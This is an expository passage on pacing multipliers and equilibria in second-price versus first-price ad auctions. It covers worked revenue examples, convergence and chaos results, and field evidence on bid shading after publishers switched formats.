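Most advertisers also have budgets. In an example from *Multiplicative Pacing Equilibria in Auction Markets* (Conitzer, Kroer and colleagues, 2019), an advertiser values each ad space at $5 and has $10 to spend in a series of second-price auctions. If it bids $5, it wins six auctions before the money runs out. If it bids $2, it avoids the expensive ones and wins seven for the same $10.

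Several advertising platforms make this adjustment automatically. They multiply all of an advertiser's bids by a pacing multiplier, a number between 0 and 1. They lower it when the advertiser is spending too fast and raise it when the advertiser is spending too slowly. In a pacing equilibrium, every bidder either spends its whole budget or has a multiplier of 1. Bidders that tie can share a space, which is realistic because one space in the model may stand for thousands of similar ones.

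Conitzer and colleagues prove that second-price auctions always have a pacing equilibrium, but may have several. In one of their examples, bidders A and B each have a budget of 1, and bidder C has a budget of 100.

| Space | Value to A, B and C | Price when A's multiplier is 1 and B's is 0.01 | Price when A's multiplier is 0.01 and B's is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 1, 0 | 0.01 (A wins) | 1 (A wins) |
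| 2 | 1, 100, 0 | 1 (B wins) | 0.01 (B wins) |
| 3 | 99, 99, 0 | 0.99 (A wins) | 0.99 (B wins) |
| 4 | 100, 0, 100 | 100 (C wins) | 1 (C wins) |
| Total revenue | | 102 | 3 |

When A bids its full values, space 2 costs B its entire budget. B therefore has to lower its bids to 1% of its values, which makes spaces 1 and 3 cheap enough for A to keep bidding in full. The same holds with A and B reversed. A, B and the first three spaces are enough to produce both equilibria, and those spaces bring in revenue of 2 in each. The large difference in total revenue comes from space 4, where A never wins but its bid sets the price C pays.

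Both equilibria in the table are unstable. In the first, if B's multiplier drifts from 0.01 to 0.0101, spaces 1 and 3 cost A 1.01, so A has to lower its multiplier. Space 2 then costs B less than its budget, so B raises its multiplier, and A's costs rise again. If both adjust in small steps, they end up at a third equilibrium, where both multipliers are about 0.02, A and B share space 3, and revenue is about 4. Other examples are more stable. In one with two bidders and four spaces, the bidder with a multiplier of 1 has money left over, so a small drift in its rival's multiplier changes nothing, and either bidder can stay in the better position.

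### Why the first-price rule gives one forecast

For the same bidders and spaces, the first-price rule has only one equilibrium, which yields revenue of 102. Conitzer, Kroer and colleagues (2019) prove in *Pacing Equilibrium in First-Price Auction Markets* that first-price pacing multipliers are always unique.

The proof first shows that if two sets of multipliers each keep every bidder within budget, so does the set that gives each bidder the higher of its two multipliers. A bidder pays its own bid, so its prices are the same as in the set its multiplier came from. Its rivals bid at least as much as in that set, so it wins no more and stays within budget. There is therefore a single highest set of multipliers, and this is the only equilibrium. The argument fails for second-price auctions because a rival's higher bid raises the price of whatever the bidder still wins.

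The price rule also affects how much a small budget cut can reduce revenue. Suppose one advertiser values two spaces at 100 each, and a rival with no budget limit values the first at 1 and the second at 101. Under the second-price rule, cutting the first advertiser's budget from 1.01 to 0.99 reduces revenue from 101 to 2, even though there is only one equilibrium before the cut. The advertiser can no longer afford the first space at its price of 1, so it has to cut all its bids by 99%, including the losing bid that set the price of the second space. Under the first-price rule, the same cut reduces revenue only from 102.01 to 102. In general, a budget cut under the first-price rule never reduces revenue by more than the amount of the cut.

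Adding a bidder can lower second-price revenue too. In a simplified version of an example from the second-price paper, there are three spaces:

- Bidder X values space 1 at 101 and has no budget limit.
- Bidder Y values the three spaces at 100, 200 and 10, and has a budget of 10.1.
- Bidder Z values space 3 at 1 and has no budget limit.

X wins space 1 for 100, while Y wins space 2 for nothing and space 3 for 1, so revenue is 101. Then a fourth bidder arrives that values only space 2, at 10. Spaces 2 and 3 would now cost Y 11 together, which is over its budget, so Y's multiplier falls to 0.1. Y's bid for space 1 drops from 100 to 10, and so does the price X pays. Revenue falls to 21. Under the first-price rule, an extra bidder never lowers revenue.

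Monotone comparative statics cannot predict the direction of such changes, because second-price multipliers are not consistently complements or substitutes. When one bidder lowers its multiplier, a rival may win more spaces and have to lower its own multiplier, or it may pay less for the spaces it already wins and be able to raise its multiplier.

### How often are there several equilibria?

Large revenue differences between equilibria seem to be rare in practice. Conitzer and colleagues generated 2,450 random second-price markets with 2 to 10 bidders and 4 to 14 spaces, and searched for the equilibria with the highest and lowest revenue. With a five-minute limit per search, they found both in 41% to 73% of the markets, depending on how they generated the markets. The two revenues were equal in about 97% or more of these cases. The largest gap was 44%.

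They also built small markets from real bidding data for 50 combinations of country and hour. They could solve at least one version of 43 of these, and revenue differed in only one, by 0.03%.

The unsolved markets could have larger gaps. But every market with a gap took less than ten seconds to solve, so Conitzer and colleagues suspect that the slow ones have few equilibria. A more serious limitation is that equal revenue doesn't prove there is only one equilibrium. Bidders A and B pay a total of 2 for the first three spaces in both equilibria in the table, but a different one of them wins space 3 in each. The figures are therefore more reassuring for a platform forecasting its revenue than for an advertiser forecasting what it will win.

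### Do the multipliers settle down?

Even a unique equilibrium is a useful forecast only if the bidding software reaches it. Conitzer and colleagues describe a second-price market with three bidders and six spaces. The bidders take turns choosing their best multipliers and return to their starting multipliers after five rounds, so they never reach an equilibrium, although the market has one.

In *Convergence of Pacing Dynamics in Second-Price Auction Markets*, Afiouni and Kroer (2026) give conditions that rule this out. When rivals raise their multipliers, a bidder pays more for the spaces it keeps but loses some spaces, which reduces its spending. If the price increases that these losses don't offset always account for less than half of the bidder's spending, its own multiplier affects its spending more than its rivals' multipliers do. Afiouni and Kroer prove that when this condition holds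 for every bidder, there is only one equilibrium and repeated best responses converge to it. Software that adjusts its multiplier after each auction also converges to it under a slightly stronger version of the condition.

The condition is guaranteed if each type of space has enough similar rivals bidding for it, but not simply because the market as a whole has many bidders. Pacing may be unstable where one advertiser wins by a wide margin and much weaker rivals set its price. In the first equilibrium in the table, for example, A bids 100 for space 1 and B bids 0.01. LinkedIn and X still use second-price auctions with pacing, and platforms like these could check their bid records for such segments before changing a rule.

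Software can behave even less predictably when advertisers set a target for return on spending, such as at least $2 of value for each dollar. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) proves that second-price bidding with such targets can be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow until long-run prediction is practically impossible. This can happen with only two bidders and two ad spaces if the software adjusts its multipliers in large steps. It can also happen with continuous adjustment, but the proof for that case uses a market designed to imitate a chaotic electronic circuit. The results rule out a general guarantee of convergence, but they don't show that real advertising markets are chaotic.

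Anagnostides and colleagues cite two earlier papers showing that, even without convergence, markets with closely related bidding rules achieve at least half of the highest possible welfare, measured in a way that accounts for budgets. A platform could rely on that guarantee even if it could not predict any advertiser's bids.

First-price auctions no longer have a unique equilibrium if bidders choose multipliers to maximise profit rather than only to stay within budget. *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (Filos-Ratsikas, Kokkalis and Latifian, 2026) shows that there may then be no equilibrium in which bidders don't randomise, even with two bidders and two spaces.

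For example, suppose A values both spaces at 1, while B values only the second, at 0.8. A faces no competition for the first space, but it has to use the same multiplier for both. If B bids less than 0.5, A's best response is to bid slightly more and win both spaces. If B bids more than 0.5, A does better by giving up the second space and bidding almost nothing for the first. B then needs only a tiny bid to win the second space, so it lowers its bid, A outbids it again, and the cycle restarts. Early search-advertising auctions, in which winners also paid their own bids, had similar cycles.

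When an equilibrium does exist, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove that the spaces go to bidders whose total value for them is at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the maximum. They also show that in some markets even the best equilibrium does no better than this. The first-price rule therefore gives a unique forecast only for software that bids in full whenever its budget allows. Advertisers that shade their bids for profit, as the real switch to first-price auctions required, need a different forecast.

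### What happened when publishers switched

*Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (Goke, Weintraub and colleagues, 2021; revised July 2026) studied four groups of publishers that changed from second-price to first-price auctions between 2017 and 2020. The data came from the advertising exchange Xandr, formerly AppNexus, and recorded how many ad spaces each publisher sold to each bidder every day and for how much.

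Publishers switched on different dates, so Goke and colleagues could compare those that had just switched with those that had not. For example, a global company switched 160 publishers in smaller countries in September 2017, but kept the old rule for its 38 publishers in larger countries until February 2018. In the 30 days after the first switch, the average price in the smaller countries rose from $0.61 to $0.85 per thousand spaces, while the price in the larger countries fell by 8%.

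Two comparisons estimate the effect. The simple one measures how much more prices changed for the publishers that switched than for the others, after allowing for seasonal patterns. The synthetic one gives more weight to publishers and weeks that resemble the switching group before the change, which helps when the two groups' prices were already moving differently.

| Date of switch | Publishers | Price jump, simple comparison | Price jump, synthetic comparison | Later prices, synthetic comparison |
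|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 160 | 73% | 43% | Still higher after 10 weeks |
| September 2019 | 44 | 34% | 25% | Near the old level by about week 10 |
| April 2020 | 15 | 41% | 25% | Near the old level by about week 15 |
| June 2020 | 1 | 63% | No significant jump | Too uncertain to say |

Goke and colleagues suggest that many bidders at first shaded their bids too little, then gradually learned to shade more. If all bidders had moved straight to the new equilibrium, prices would have changed once and then remained stable. Bidders had been told about the switch in advance, and every bid request included the auction type, so a lack of information about the rule did not cause the delay.

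It is unclear whether bidders learned faster with experience. In the simple comparison, the price rise faded after about 60 days in the 2019 switch and about 30 days in both 2020 switches, which might suggest faster learning. In the synthetic comparison, however, prices took longer to return to their old level after April 2020 than after September 2019. The lack of a clear jump in June 2020 could mean that bidders already knew how to shade their bids, but that result comes from a single publisher.

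Differences in how quickly bidding programs adjusted provide more direct evidence of learning. Some advertisers used bidding software from Xandr, which had also coordinated the change of format. After the September 2017 switch, the average price these advertisers paid rose by 39%, but it was no longer significantly higher after six days. For the other bidders, it rose by 84% and stayed high for the full 60 days that Goke and colleagues examined.

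The April 2020 switch was an exception: prices rose more for Xandr's software (68%) than for the others (41%). But Xandr's software also bought 80% fewer spaces from these publishers after the switch. Goke and colleagues think it may have shaded so heavily that it won only the spaces its advertisers valued most, which would raise the average price even though it was bidding less.

Fixed advertising budgets could produce a similar jump, because spending the same money on fewer spaces raises the average price. But in most of the switches, the number of spaces sold didn't fall significantly. The exception was September 2019, when the average price rose by 21% from the 30 days before the switch to the 30 days after, while the number of spaces sold fell by 43% and daily revenue by 31%. A fixed budget can't fully explain that case either, because total spending fell. Since revenue fell while the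 average price rose, price alone is also a poor measure of how well a new auction works for a publisher.

Adjustment could take even longer, according to another field study cited by Goke and colleagues. Miguel Alcobendas and Robert Zeithammer analysed detailed bids for one publisher on a platform that switched in early 2019. Three months after the switch, bidders were still shading too little for about half of the advertisements in the study.

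### Learning agents in both auctions

The return of prices towards their old level fits the forecast that both rules bring in the same revenue. But we can't tell from the data whether bidders had reached an equilibrium, because what the spaces were worth to each advertiser is private. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* avoids this problem by simulating bidders with known values. The simulated agents used several common learning algorithms and had no information about how their rivals' values were distributed. In both types of auction, they moved towards the calculated equilibrium.

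The equilibrium depends on what the agents maximise. Advertisers often judge bidding companies by return on investment (profit divided by cost) instead of total profit. Suppose a space is worth $10 and the software lowers its first-price bid from $5 to $4. If it still wins, its profit rises by 20%, from $5 to $6, but its return on investment rises by 50%, from 1 to 1.5. Software that maximises return on investment therefore has more reason to shade its bids, even if it wins less often. In a second-price auction, a lower bid doesn't reduce the price, so the software has no such reason to shade.

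With bidders of this kind, first-price auctions earn less than second-price auctions, especially when there are few bidders. A platform that saw revenue fall after switching to first-price auctions might suspect the software of collusion, although each program could be responding competitively. The simulations don't rule out collusion in real markets. They kept conditions constant, and other researchers have found that some Q-learning programs learn to bid too little in first-price auctions.

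### How long should a trial last?

Testing the protocol's lower fee on only some agents could hide a large effect because too few others would adopt the protocol. A trial can also mislead if it is too short, as the advertising switches show. A one-week trial after the September 2019 switch would have shown first-price auctions raising prices by about a quarter, while a ten-week trial would have shown little or no increase.

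Waiting until prices stop moving is safer than fixing the length of a trial in advance, but it can also fail. In some of the estimates for September 2019, prices rose again after week 10, and Goke and colleagues have no clear explanation. After the 2017 switch, prices were still higher when the comparison publishers switched too, so it's unclear from the data whether the increase was part of a new equilibrium or would have faded with more time. To measure the long-run effect, a company would need to keep some publishers on the old rule for longer than it expects the adjustment to take.

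The bidders that adapt fastest can indicate early where prices are heading. In 2017, the price paid through Xandr's software was back near its old level within a week, which suggested that much of the increase came from other bidders shading too little. This is only a rough guide, because a fast learner's best bid may change once slower rivals catch up.

If most of the bidding software maximises return on investment, a short trial could be misleading even about the direction of the effect. Revenue might jump in the first week because bidders haven't yet learned to shade their bids, then settle below its old level once they have.
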